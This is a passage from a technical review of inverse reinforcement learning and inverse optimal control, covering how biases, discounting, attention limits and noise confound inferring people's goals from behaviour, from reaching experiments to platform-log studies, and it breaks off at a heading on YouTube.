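The case for the conjecture is that a sensible account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and their opinions can change with the order of the questions, so it is hard to see how a short program could settle the matter.

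Someone trying to help a smoker needs to know which part of the behaviour is the goal, because the right help depends on it. A similar ambiguity arises in physics, where the history of the universe is split into laws and starting conditions, and some contrived split might be nearly as short to describe as the usual one. This hardly matters to physicists as long as both splits predict the same history.

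Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals from behaviour plus a few such assumptions. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

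### Errors in ordinary records

Real records contain far less than Christiano's table. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe several ways in which they mislead an analyst.

The model can be wrong about which options the person had. If someone couldn't post because they were on a plane, a model that assumes they could may infer that they didn't want to. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the mind. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels the blow as an action treats the reflex as evidence about the pilot's values.

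An analyst can also infer the wrong goal by misjudging what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, an analyst who assumes perfect memory will conclude that a person who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

Long-term plans are hard to detect in short records. Most online services have brief records of many people, and even a long record usually covers only what someone does online. A platform's log may show that a student reads course notes every night but not that the student is preparing for an exam. An analyst with only that log could easily conclude that the student reads the notes for pleasure.

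A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%, so an analyst who picks the model with the higher score will conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks.

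The right account does not always predict finer details better than its rivals. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from language. Linguists have good reason to think that sentences are built like trees, yet models based on trees predicted the next word less well than models that used only the preceding words.

A change in circumstances can expose the error. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model that treats the boring task as a pleasure predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly under many conditions, yet they think it may be false. A cost function can therefore pass such counterfactual tests without describing what the person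 values.

Some researchers suggest looking at the choices people make after enough thought, advice and experience. This seems sensible, but it assumes that reflection brings people closer to their real values, and nobody can confirm that from a log of choices.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate summarise theorems from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The theorems concern an analyst who has unlimited data but assumes a different behavioural model from the one the person follows. By one standard, the error is harmless if the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

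A wrong temperature is harmless by both standards, because it only rescales the recovered rewards.

Skalse and Abate compared the three standard behavioural models and found that the assumption of perfect optimality is highly sensitive to error. The softmax rule applied to the values of the best plan, which they call Boltzmann rationality, tolerates at least moderate errors, and the maximum-entropy model falls in between. Boltzmann rationality is robust because the analyst reads the values directly from the choice probabilities. If the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one, the recovered reward will have the right optimal policy, even if the frequencies don't follow the softmax rule. In the maximum-entropy model, the value of a situation also depends on how evenly the person spreads their choices there, so wrong frequencies can do more damage.

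This robustness is less useful for studying people than it sounds, because someone with a strong habit or temptation may choose the worse option most of the time.

All three models give wrong results when the discount factor or the transition law is wrong. For example, the app user dislikes opening the app (a reward of −1), enjoys lingering (a reward of 2), and has a discount factor β of 0.9. An analyst who assumes that β is 0.5, and correctly gives staying away and closing a reward of 0, still fits the log perfectly. But the recovered rewards are 0.12 for opening and 3.12 for lingering, so opening looks mildly pleasant. If the developer makes every visit end after one period, the analyst predicts that the user will open the app 74% of the time, while the true figure is 55%.

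Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting somewhat surprising, since analysts often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. However, these theorems only classify errors as harmless or harmful, and an error classified as harmful can have little effect in practice. Assuming a discount factor of 0.89 in the app example would give a reward of −0.97 for opening, which is close enough for most purposes. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines the size of the error.

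### People who change their minds

Discounting by a constant factor is the only kind under which a person's preference between two future plans never changes merely because time passes. Psychologists have found that people often fit hyperbolic discounting instead, where a reward d periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + kd).

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example of a person with a discount rate of k = 1 per day. This person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to the $100.

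Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a similar example about a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period −16, the benefits in the period after that 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

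People's behaviour then depends on how well they know themselves. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Under a constant discount factor, all three would behave the same way.

Even when the analyst knows exactly how a person discounts, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose people in the log usually join and then usually go home, and the analyst correctly assumes that they are naive and that k is 1. The rewards above fit, but so do rewards of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the later benefits. Under both sets of rewards, joining looks better than going home by 1, and exercising then looks worse than going home by 1, so the softmax probabilities are identical. But the original rewards describe someone who wants to be fit and gives in to the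 temptation to go home, while the alternative rewards describe someone who likes being a member and has no interest in exercise. If we count every period equally, the first person should exercise, for a total reward of 13, and the second should join but never exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment where the decisions come to an end, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under a constant discount factor. The only exception is when that factor matches the person's own discounting from this period to the next. So an adviser who wants to know what a more patient version of the person would choose usually can't find out from a record of the person's behaviour.

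A different offer might distinguish a naive person who wants to be fit from someone who only likes being a member. Suppose the gym sells a slightly cheaper membership that doesn't allow members to skip. The naive person expects to exercise anyway and takes the discount, while the person who only likes being a member refuses it.

Skalse and Abate leave open which of these types best describes people and what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong kind of discounting. Steinhardt and Evans simulated one case of this mistake. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. A hyperbolic discounter could wait this long and still care a lot about the paper, because doing the tedious work tomorrow always seems less unpleasant than doing it today.

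After six days in which Alice hadn't finished the task, a model that assumed optimal behaviour with softmax noise assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

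### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues built a method that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. It covers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated ones, or not hyperbolic discounters at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the person's actions.

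In the main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café along the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. This route makes little sense for a person who prefers donuts, because another branch of the shop is closer to the start. It does fit a naive person, who prefers the café and doesn't foresee giving in to temptation near the donut shop. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee this and take a longer route to avoid the shop. However, a person on the longer route might instead be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

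Evans and colleagues then used three trips, two ending with donuts and one at the café. A method that assumed no hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts. Their own method gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the person took the longer route on the one café trip.

When 50 human judges saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is consistent with an even split. Still, the result suggests that people don't simply count choices, because then most would have said donuts. In a separate experiment, 120 judges knew the person was familiar with the area and had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for a detour into the donut shop. Judges without this background more often mentioned false beliefs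 or ordinary preferences.

These experiments compare a method's conclusions with human opinion, and nobody knows how often human opinion is right about such cases. The human judges may share the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be learned from observation.

### Two systems in one user

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan worried about platform users who click without thinking. Psychologists often describe such behaviour using a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* gives each system its own reward function and discount factor. System 2 can override system 1, but this takes effort in proportion to what system 1 loses.

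The paper's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie, but the same numbers can also describe a user choosing between scrolling and calling a friend. System 1 gives scrolling a reward of 1 and calling a reward of 0. System 2 gives scrolling −1 and calling 1. If effort subtracts ψ for each unit of system 1 reward the user gives up, scrolling is worth −1 overall and calling is worth 1 − ψ. The user calls only if ψ is at most 2.

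The limit is higher for a choice about tomorrow, because system 1 discounts the future more than system 2 does. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A user with ψ = 3 therefore scrolls tonight but would commit to calling tomorrow.

An analyst who assumes a single rational system will conclude that scrolling is better, and the platform might then put the feed one tap closer. But removing the feed would raise the user's outcome from −1 to 1 by system 2's standard, because the user would have no temptation to overcome. The paper reports that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can lead to recommendations that leave such a person worse off, and that an adapted version can infer the person's goals correctly.

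This account has an advantage over hyperbolic discounting, which leaves unclear whether to serve the person who joined the gym or the same person one period later. But its answer is clear because it assumes that system 2's reward is the true one. Someone who believes that spontaneous pleasures are part of a good life could accept all the click data and still reject that assumption.

### Simulations with a known cost

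Nobody can check a cost function recovered from a real person's behaviour against the true one. Researchers can instead test a method in simulation by choosing a cost function, generating behaviour from it, and checking whether the method recovers it.

Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, did this with a simple walker made of a torso and two jointed legs. The walker took the step that minimised a weighted sum of the squared torque at the hips, the squared torque at the knees and the rate at which the torques changed. Their method recovered the weights from a single step with an average error below 1%. They then introduced one error at a time.

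| Error introduced | Recovered weights | Fit to the observed step |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise of 5% | Smallest error of the four tests | Worst of the four tests |
| Legs 10% heavier in the analyst's model | Most important costs still identified | About ten times worse than without errors |
| Speed 10% higher in the analyst's model | Most important costs still identified | About ten times worse than without errors |
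| Three irrelevant costs added to the list | Largest error of the four tests | About as good as without errors |

The irrelevant costs were torso angle, foot height and the difference between the step length and a target. In one of the four weightings that Rebula and colleagues tried, the method gave these costs substantial weight because a combination of them could approximate the real costs. An analyst who judged by the fit would have trusted these wrong weights and doubted the nearly correct ones from the noisy test. This is a problem for studies of people, where nobody knows which costs to include.

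Rebula and colleagues also warn that an analyst can confuse requirements with preferences. If the model leaves out a constraint of the task, the analyst may mistake behaviour required by that constraint for the walker's preference.

The simulated walker always took the best step, so these tests cover errors about the body and the task but not about the mind. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports tests in which the simulated person was biased. On random decision problems and in a driving task, assuming the softmax rule led to much worse inferences than modelling the correct bias. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength could still do much better than one who assumed the softmax rule. In one comparison, allowing for short-sighted planning helped considerably even when the analyst assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

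*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, and tests the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Under these conditions, halving the error in the model halves the maximum error in the reward.

Without some conditions, small errors about behaviour can become large errors about rewards. Take the version where every visit ends after one period whatever the user does, and suppose a user finds closing the app so painful that lingering is worth 11 more. They should close it about twice in 100,000 periods. If they also close it by accident in 1% of periods and the analyst doesn't allow for this, the analyst will infer a difference of about 4.6 instead of 11.

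### Modelling the mistakes

An obvious remedy is to learn the planner along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call a 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a promising attempt at this. It starts with a planner that follows the softmax rule and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The starting point acts as a normative assumption because it favours explanations in which the person is roughly rational over those in which they want to be ill.

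An analyst can also learn the planner from a person's behaviour in tasks where the reward is known, such as a game with cash prizes. This gives evidence about the person's biases in other settings, provided the same biases operate there. That is doubtful for temptation, since someone may plan patiently in a cash game and still scroll on their phone all night.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models limited attention. In its model, a driver plans using a mental picture that includes only some of the objects on the road. Including another object takes more mental effort but may prevent a crash. Drivers also have habits of attention, such as ignoring ice because they learned to drive in a warm place. The method infers these habits from how people drive.

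In a simple grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the habits for ice and traffic cones well, but not the habit for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving gave little evidence of the habit. The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in road scenes from a Waymo dataset, using about 12 minutes of driving for each.

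Banerjee and colleagues also applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of a driver who ignored ice. The method could explain this behaviour only through extra rewards for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The best-fitting model behaved more noisily than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Such a poor fit can at least warn an analyst that the behavioural model is wrong, but it occurred here only because the reward could take few forms. A fully flexible reward, such as the logarithm of the policy, would have fitted the behaviour perfectly.

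A larger limitation is that the method assumes the driver's reward is known and infers only the mistakes. Most other methods do the reverse, inferring the reward from an assumed model of the mistakes. The hard problem is to infer both, which Banerjee and colleagues list as future work, along with tests on real people.

People may also choose badly because they are still learning what they like. A new user of a film service may try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and an analyst who assumes the user already knew this will conclude that they like variety. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from such a person under two assumptions about how they learn.

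In one version, the observer assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person likes the alternatives. Someone who always picks the same film may like it far more than the others or like them all equally. Their loss is zero in either case, so their choices don't show which is true.

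In the other version, the person follows the softmax rule, and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. The observer can then infer the rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies, much as in Hotz and Miller's method. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The bound on this error is weak when the person chooses some options very rarely, so a person who makes fewer mistakes can be harder to learn from. For example, someone who settles on thrillers almost at once leaves hardly any evidence of whether they would choose a comedy or a documentary if no thrillers were available.

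## Laboratory experiments on movement and choice

An analyst with only a platform's log has to guess what a person could do, what they expected, and how much of their behaviour was error. In a laboratory study of movement, the experimenter can measure some of this. The experimenter chooses the task and, after measuring the participant's arm, can use mechanics to calculate the transition law. They can also run separate trials to measure how much the participant's hand varies when they try to repeat a movement. The participant can repeat a movement dozens of times in an hour, which provides plenty of data on each situation.

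Experimenters can sometimes impose a cost, for example by paying participants only when they hit a target. Participants still have their own costs, such as effort or boredom, which researchers must infer using inverse optimal control.

### What the person infers and what the experimenter infers

Someone reaching for a cup has to use imperfect sight and touch to work out where their hand is. An experimenter with a camera knows where the hand is, but not where the person thinks it is or what commands their muscles received. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) treats the person's inference and the experimenter's as separate problems.

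On the person's side, they use a linear system like Kalman's but add two realistic features. The person sees the state of their arm only through noise, and stronger muscle commands produce more variable movements:

x′ = Ax + Bu + constant noise + noise proportional to u

Here x is the state of the arm (its position, velocity and force), u is the command and x′ is the next state. The person keeps a running estimate of x and sets each command in proportion to that estimate, using the proportions that minimise the expected cost. Nobody has an exact solution for the best proportions when noise grows with effort, so Schultheis and colleagues use Emanuel Todorov's 2005 approximate method.

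On the experimenter's side, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Guess the cost parameters and compute how a person with those costs would estimate and act.
2. Start with a probability distribution over what the person currently believes about their arm.
3. Use this distribution to predict the next recorded position.
4. Note how probable the actual recorded position was under that prediction.
5. Use the recorded position to update the distribution over the person's beliefs, and go back to step 3.

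Multiplying the probabilities from step 4 gives the likelihood of the whole movement, and the experimenter looks for the cost parameters that maximise it. The method has to track the beliefs because an early misjudgement can affect commands much later in the movement. The distributions in this model are not exactly bell-shaped, so the method replaces each one with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance.

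Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with a single joint. The simulated person minimised

(final distance from target)² + (v · final velocity)² + (f · final force)² + r · (average squared command)

and the method had to recover v, f and r. It received everything else, including the size of the noise. With 100 movements per test, the average error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, or about 3% if the logarithms are natural ones. A version that ignored the noise from effort had an error of 1.77, which would be a factor of nearly six. Replacing that noise with constant noise of the correct average size, which an experimenter would not normally know, still left an error of 0.70.

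A person may move gently because strong motor commands would make them miss. An analyst whose model leaves this out will probably attribute the gentle movement to a dislike of effort, which plausibly explains the large error.

When the experimenter could see only the hand's position, the errors rose to 0.11 for v and 0.26 for f. Movements generated from the recovered costs still closely resembled the originals, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights can produce almost the same movements, a practical version of the non-uniqueness that the theorems describe.

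The only real data came from a rhesus monkey that reached from a central point to a target and held its hand there for a reward. The recovered costs generated movements that looked like the monkey's. This is encouraging for the model of reaching, but it can't confirm that the recovered costs are correct.

### Liking the light or needing it

A person's uncertainty can also look like a preference. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) studied this with a standard problem in which an agent has to reach a target in a partly dark room. The agent is less able to tell where it is the further it is from a light, so the best plan is often to walk to the light first, even when the target is in the other direction.

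The agent may make this detour because it needs the light to get its bearings, or because it likes being there. In the model, the parameter σ sets how quickly the agent's sight worsens with distance from the light, and the parameter c sets the cost of being away from it. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories with σ at 0.2 and c at zero, so the agent had no liking for the light.

Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor sight. A maximum-entropy method with no model of what the agent could see found the right target but inferred that the agent liked being in that part of the room. The same confusion could arise when a person keeps opening an app, because they may enjoy it or may just be unsure whether a message has arrived.

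The method tracks the agent's beliefs in much the same way as the 2021 method, but it also handles nonlinear systems, such as a two-jointed arm, by treating them as approximately linear near each point of the recorded movement. It can estimate the noise in the agent's senses and muscles together with the costs.

Straub and colleagues tested this on four more tasks, using 100 parameter sets per task and 50 simulated trajectories per set. The median error in the recovered parameters was 11% for reaching, 12% for balancing a pendulum, 31% for walking to a target and 41% for balancing a pole on a cart. The maximum-entropy method's errors ranged from 93% to 382%. Part of this gap arose because two of the four parameters tested described noise, which maximum-entropy methods were not designed to estimate.

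Straub and colleagues also simulated the data for reaching and walking, which they call "human behavioral tasks". The simulated agents planned with the kind of approximate method that the inference assumes, so the tests leave open whether people plan this way.

### When a belief and a cost look the same

Sometimes even the right model can't separate a person's beliefs from their cost function without a better experiment. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) examines single actions such as throwing a bean bag at a target. Participants often throw too short. They may underestimate the distance because they expect targets to be close, or they may judge the distance well but want to save effort.

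People's errors in judging distance grow roughly in proportion to the distance, so the model combines sight and expectation on a logarithmic scale. If a person trusts both equally, their estimate is the geometric mean of the distance they see and the distance they expect. Suppose one person expects targets at 2.25 metres and throws as far as they think the target is. Another expects targets at 4 metres but saves effort by throwing only three quarters of the estimated distance. Apart from small corrections for noise, their average throws are as follows.

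| Target | Expects 2.25 m, no cost of effort | Expects 4 m, saves effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, clearly visible | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 4 m, clearly visible | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 m, blurred | 2.6 m | 3.0 m |

The two people throw the same distance for every clearly visible target, so recording more of these throws would not help tell them apart. Blurring the target makes both rely more on their expectations. The last row shows their throws if expectation counts for three quarters of the estimate. The first person's throw gets shorter, but the second's doesn't change because they already expected a target at 4 metres. The analyst can estimate the effect of the blur from the throws, since they vary less with the real distance when a person relies more on expectation.

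Straub and colleagues demonstrated this remedy in simulation. With 45 throws at each of two levels of visual uncertainty, their method estimated both the expected distance and the cost of effort with good precision. With 90 throws at a single level, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated, so an error in one could offset an error in the other. The remedy assumes that blurring the target changes only what people see. If participants stop trying when the target is hard to see, their costs have changed too.

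Costs other than effort can also be mistaken for beliefs. In another simulation, the person minded overshooting about two and a half times as much as undershooting, which also produced short throws. The method again had difficulty distinguishing this cost from an expectation of close targets. When Straub and colleagues gave the method the true value of either the belief or the cost, its estimate of the other improved.

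To make these calculations fast, the researchers trained a neural network to choose the action with the lowest expected cost for any combination of beliefs, noise and costs. After 10 minutes of training, the method could analyse 60 responses in about 10 seconds. Where an exact solution existed, the method recovered the parameters as well with the network as with that solution.

They also applied the method to human data from three earlier experiments, comparing seven forms of cost function. One participant threw bean bags too far at near targets and too short at far ones. The method explained this by inferring that the participant expected a target distance close to the real average of about 2.15 metres. A cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the others. For a participant who slid a virtual puck by holding down a button, the data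 couldn't distinguish between the cost functions. A third participant had to produce forces of a given strength, and the inferred beliefs depended heavily on the assumed cost function.

The last result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to infer a cost function from behaviour, because this participant was quite accurate and the task was very simple.

### What an arm movement costs

An experimenter can also choose a task in which different costs lead to visibly different behaviour. When people reach for a point on a table, many plausible costs predict nearly the same path. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, therefore replaced the point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres high. With their eyes closed, twenty seated participants quickly touched the bar at any height they liked, 20 times from each of five starting postures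 (2,000 movements in total).

Berret and colleagues considered eight quantities from earlier research that people might minimise when they move. Some measured how jerkily the hand or the joints moved, and others the turning forces at the joints, the mechanical energy used or nerve activity. They assumed that each person minimised a weighted sum of these. A computer program tried a set of weights, calculated the best movement from each posture, compared it with the person's average movement and adjusted the weights. Each try could take several minutes.

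On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the total cost and the smoothness of joint motion about 35%. These percentages are shares of the cost, not the weights, which depend on the units. A mixture of essentially these two costs described 15 of the 20 participants well, and participants' average errors ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 centimetres.

The shape of the movements suggests why a single cost function was not enough. From two of the starting postures, a model that optimised only joint smoothness would have curved the finger's path in the opposite direction from the real one. A model that minimised only energy would have curved it in the right direction but too much. A fixed mixture of the two got the curvature about right. It was less accurate in predicting where people would touch the bar, with an error of about 8 centimetres, compared with 5 for joint smoothness alone and 11 for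 energy alone.

Berret and colleagues chose this mixture using the same movements on which they then compared it with the single costs, which gave the mixture an advantage. But they also tested it on reaches to a single point and found that it predicted those accurately. They acknowledge that their program might have missed better weights, and that a theory in which the brain can mix any costs "could be unfalsifiable". They respond that they used a short list of costs with a physical meaning.

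A mixture of costs can always fit at least as well as any one of them, because all the weight can go on one cost if the others don't help. The benefit can be small, though. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), a composite cost missed the recorded movements by an average of 5.5 centimetres, compared with 6.2 for a cost based only on how the arm moves, and the difference was not statistically significant. A cost based on energy alone did much worse, at 15.5 centimetres.

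### Costs that change during a movement

The cost function could also change during a movement. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using data from two of Berret's participants. They divided each movement into equal sections and gave each section its own weights for seven costs. For each posture, they fitted the weights to ten of the first participant's movements and tested them on the other ten and on the second participant's movements. The table gives the average error in the joint angles.

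| Movements | One section | Six sections | Eight sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 10.4° | 6.4° | 5.6° |
| Same participant, held back | 10.9° | 7.7° | 7.0° |
| Second participant | 11.5° | 7.9° | 8.2° |

Using eight sections instead of one raises the number of weights for each posture from seven to 56. The error on the held-back movements still fell by about a third, so the extra weights did more than fit the quirks of particular trials. For the second participant, however, eight sections did no better than six. The benefit also varied a lot between postures. For movements from the fourth posture, the error was about 3 degrees with either one section or eight.

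These tests are easier to pass than they look, because the held-back movements were repeats of the ones used for fitting. The average of the ten fitted movements, with no cost function, might have predicted the other ten just as well. To show that changing costs explain more than an average does, the fitted cost weights would have to predict something an average can't, such as a reach from a new posture or with a load strapped to the arm.

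Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to such a test by looking for one changing cost function that would work for 15 participants and all five postures. They fitted it to 75 movements, one per participant and posture, and report an error of 11.2 degrees, 27% lower than the 15.4 degrees obtained with the fixed weights from Berret's approach.

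The figure of 11.2 appears to be a mistake. It matches, to two decimal places, the result for the fifth posture in a different analysis, where each participant and posture had its own weights. The paper's results for the five postures under the shared cost function average about 12.5 degrees, a reduction of roughly 20%.

Even the smaller reduction may not be due to the changing weights, because the 2026 method also fitted velocities and used a different algorithm and list of costs. A fairer comparison would run the same method with constant weights, as the 2025 study did. The number of weights had also grown, because each section was now only about two samples long. A movement recorded as 70 samples would have 35 sections and 245 weights.

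One result does support the idea of a shared cost function. Fitting a separate function to each participant across all postures also gave an average error of about 12.5 degrees, no better than the shared function. People may weigh these costs alike, or the model's other errors may be large enough to hide differences between people.

The two groups disagree about what people minimise. Mehrdad and colleagues found that the acceleration of the joints dominated, especially at the start and end of the movement. Changes in the turning forces mattered less, and energy mattered little. They argue that the fixed weights fitted so badly that many other mixtures would have done equally well, which would make Berret's finding about energy unreliable. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to their own weights, which gave an average error of 12.5 degrees. Both groups find that smooth joint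 movement plays a large role, which makes it the most credible part of either answer.

Mehrdad and colleagues interpret the high weight on acceleration at the start and end of a movement as a strategy for starting smoothly and stopping precisely. But slowing down near a target doesn't require changing weights. In the model that Schultheis and colleagues used, the weights on effort stay constant, and a penalty on the final velocity is enough to slow the hand.

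Another possible explanation is that muscles can't change their force instantly, a limit that Berret's model includes and the later model leaves out. In the later model, the person controls the turning forces directly, so nothing physical prevents sudden starts. A high cost of acceleration in the first moments could make up for this omission. If so, the method represents a limit of the body as a preference, which is the error that Rebula and colleagues warned about after their tests on simulated walkers.

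### From reaching to larger choices

The simulations show that an analyst can recover a few cost weights quite accurately when the model of the body, the senses and the noise is right. The experiments on people show that such costs can describe many features of a movement, and in some cases predict new ones. Neither result is much evidence about whether someone's choice of career, or their years of posting on a social network, follows from a similar cost function.

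There is reason to expect people to be nearly optimal at reaching, since everyone has made an enormous number of reaches, each with an immediate result. By contrast, people choose a career only a few times and may wait years to find out how it went. Berret and colleagues also suggest that natural selection may have favoured movements that save energy. Experimenters can take a list of plausible costs for reaching from mechanics, but no comparable list exists for what people want from their work or their friends.

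Even in the bar experiment, two of the 20 participants didn't fit. They varied their movements far more than the rest, and one explored the whole bar during the session. The method found no sign that either was saving energy, and its errors for them were among the largest, at just over 6 centimetres. Berret and colleagues attributed this to "uncommon motivations/intentions". The participant who explored the bar may have been curious or bored, which none of the eight candidate costs could represent.

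## Studies of online platform records

An analyst working from a platform's log has none of the control that an experimenter has over a reaching task. Scale partly makes up for this, because the log can record, for years, what thousands of people choose to do.

### Predicting the next programme or post

Wang and colleagues tested their Wasserstein method on four sets of records.

| Records | Users | Options | Events | Events per user |
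|---|---|---|---|---|
| A TV streaming service (IPTV), 11 months | 7,100 | 436 programmes | 2,392,010 | 337 |
| Yelp reviews, 2004 to 2015 | 100 | 17,213 businesses | about 35,000 | 351 |
| Reddit discussions, January 2014 | 1,000 | 1,403 groups | 10,000 | 10 |
| Twitter | 280,000 | Post or stay silent | 550,000 | 2 |

For each user of the first three services, they fitted a cost function to between 50% and 80% of the data and computed the resulting policy. They then used the policy's scores to rank all the items the user might choose next. A prediction was a top-1 success if the item the user chose ranked first, and a top-5 success if it ranked among the first five. On Twitter, they ranked all 280,000 users at the time of each test post, and the right answer was the user who had posted it.

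Wang and colleagues compared the Wasserstein method with their own KL method, GAIL, behaviour cloning and two point-process models. One point-process model was a Hawkes process that treats each user-item pair as independent. The other, Coevolve, lets the features of users and items change with every interaction. The Wasserstein method had the highest success rates on all four datasets. On the first three, its success rate was on average 10 to 20% higher than those of GAIL and the KL method. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points, so a 10% gain over a competitor that succeeds 40% of the time could mean a success rate of 44% or 50%.

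Wang and colleagues take the Wasserstein method's advantage over the point-process models as support for treating users as optimisers. But the KL method also treats users as optimisers and performed much worse, so much of the gain seems to come from the Wasserstein distance. The point-process models also used fixed formulas where the Wasserstein method used a neural network. A fairer comparison would be with a method that keeps the network and the distance but drops the cost function. Wang and colleagues describe such a method in the same paper, a policy trained directly to stay close to both the recorded behaviour and the baseline, but report no results for it. If it had predicted equally well, the cost function would have added nothing to the predictions.

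The study's larger weakness is that it evaluates only predictions. Wang and colleagues write that for each user "we learn his true cost function", but they never test whether the method can recover a known cost function in simulation, as movement researchers routinely do. Without such a test, high success rates could come from a cost function that explains no more than the log-policy cost.

The small amount of data per person is also a problem. A typical Reddit user in the study has ten events, so the training data contain only five to eight of that user's choices among 1,403 groups. An analyst can't learn much about one person's cost function from so few choices without using other users' data, and the estimate then partly describes the average user.

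### Whether nine in ten users follow their friends

Wang and colleagues also report, in one sentence, that 90% of the Twitter users are influenced by their friends' behaviour in deciding when to post, while the rest are more self-centred. This is the study's only numerical finding about what drives people. They do not define influence, state a threshold for counting a user as influenced, or give a margin of error.

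These data seem unlikely to support the figure. The average user has just under two events. Some events are retweets, which always follow someone else's post, so any measure based on timing is likely to count them as influence.

Original posts can also make users seem influenced by their friends when they are not. Suppose a user's friends are so active that, 70% of the time, at least one of them has posted within the past hour. A user who ignores them and posts at two random times has a 91% chance of posting at least once within an hour after a friend. An analyst who counted one such post as evidence of influence would wrongly conclude that about nine in ten of these users follow their friends.

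One check would be to compare each user's posts with their friends' posts from the same hour on a different day. If friends prompt the user to post, the user's posts should follow the friends' posts from the same day more closely than those from the other day. Big news stories could also produce this pattern by making everyone post at once. To rule that out, the platform would have to delay friends' posts for some randomly chosen users.

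### Costly attention on YouTube

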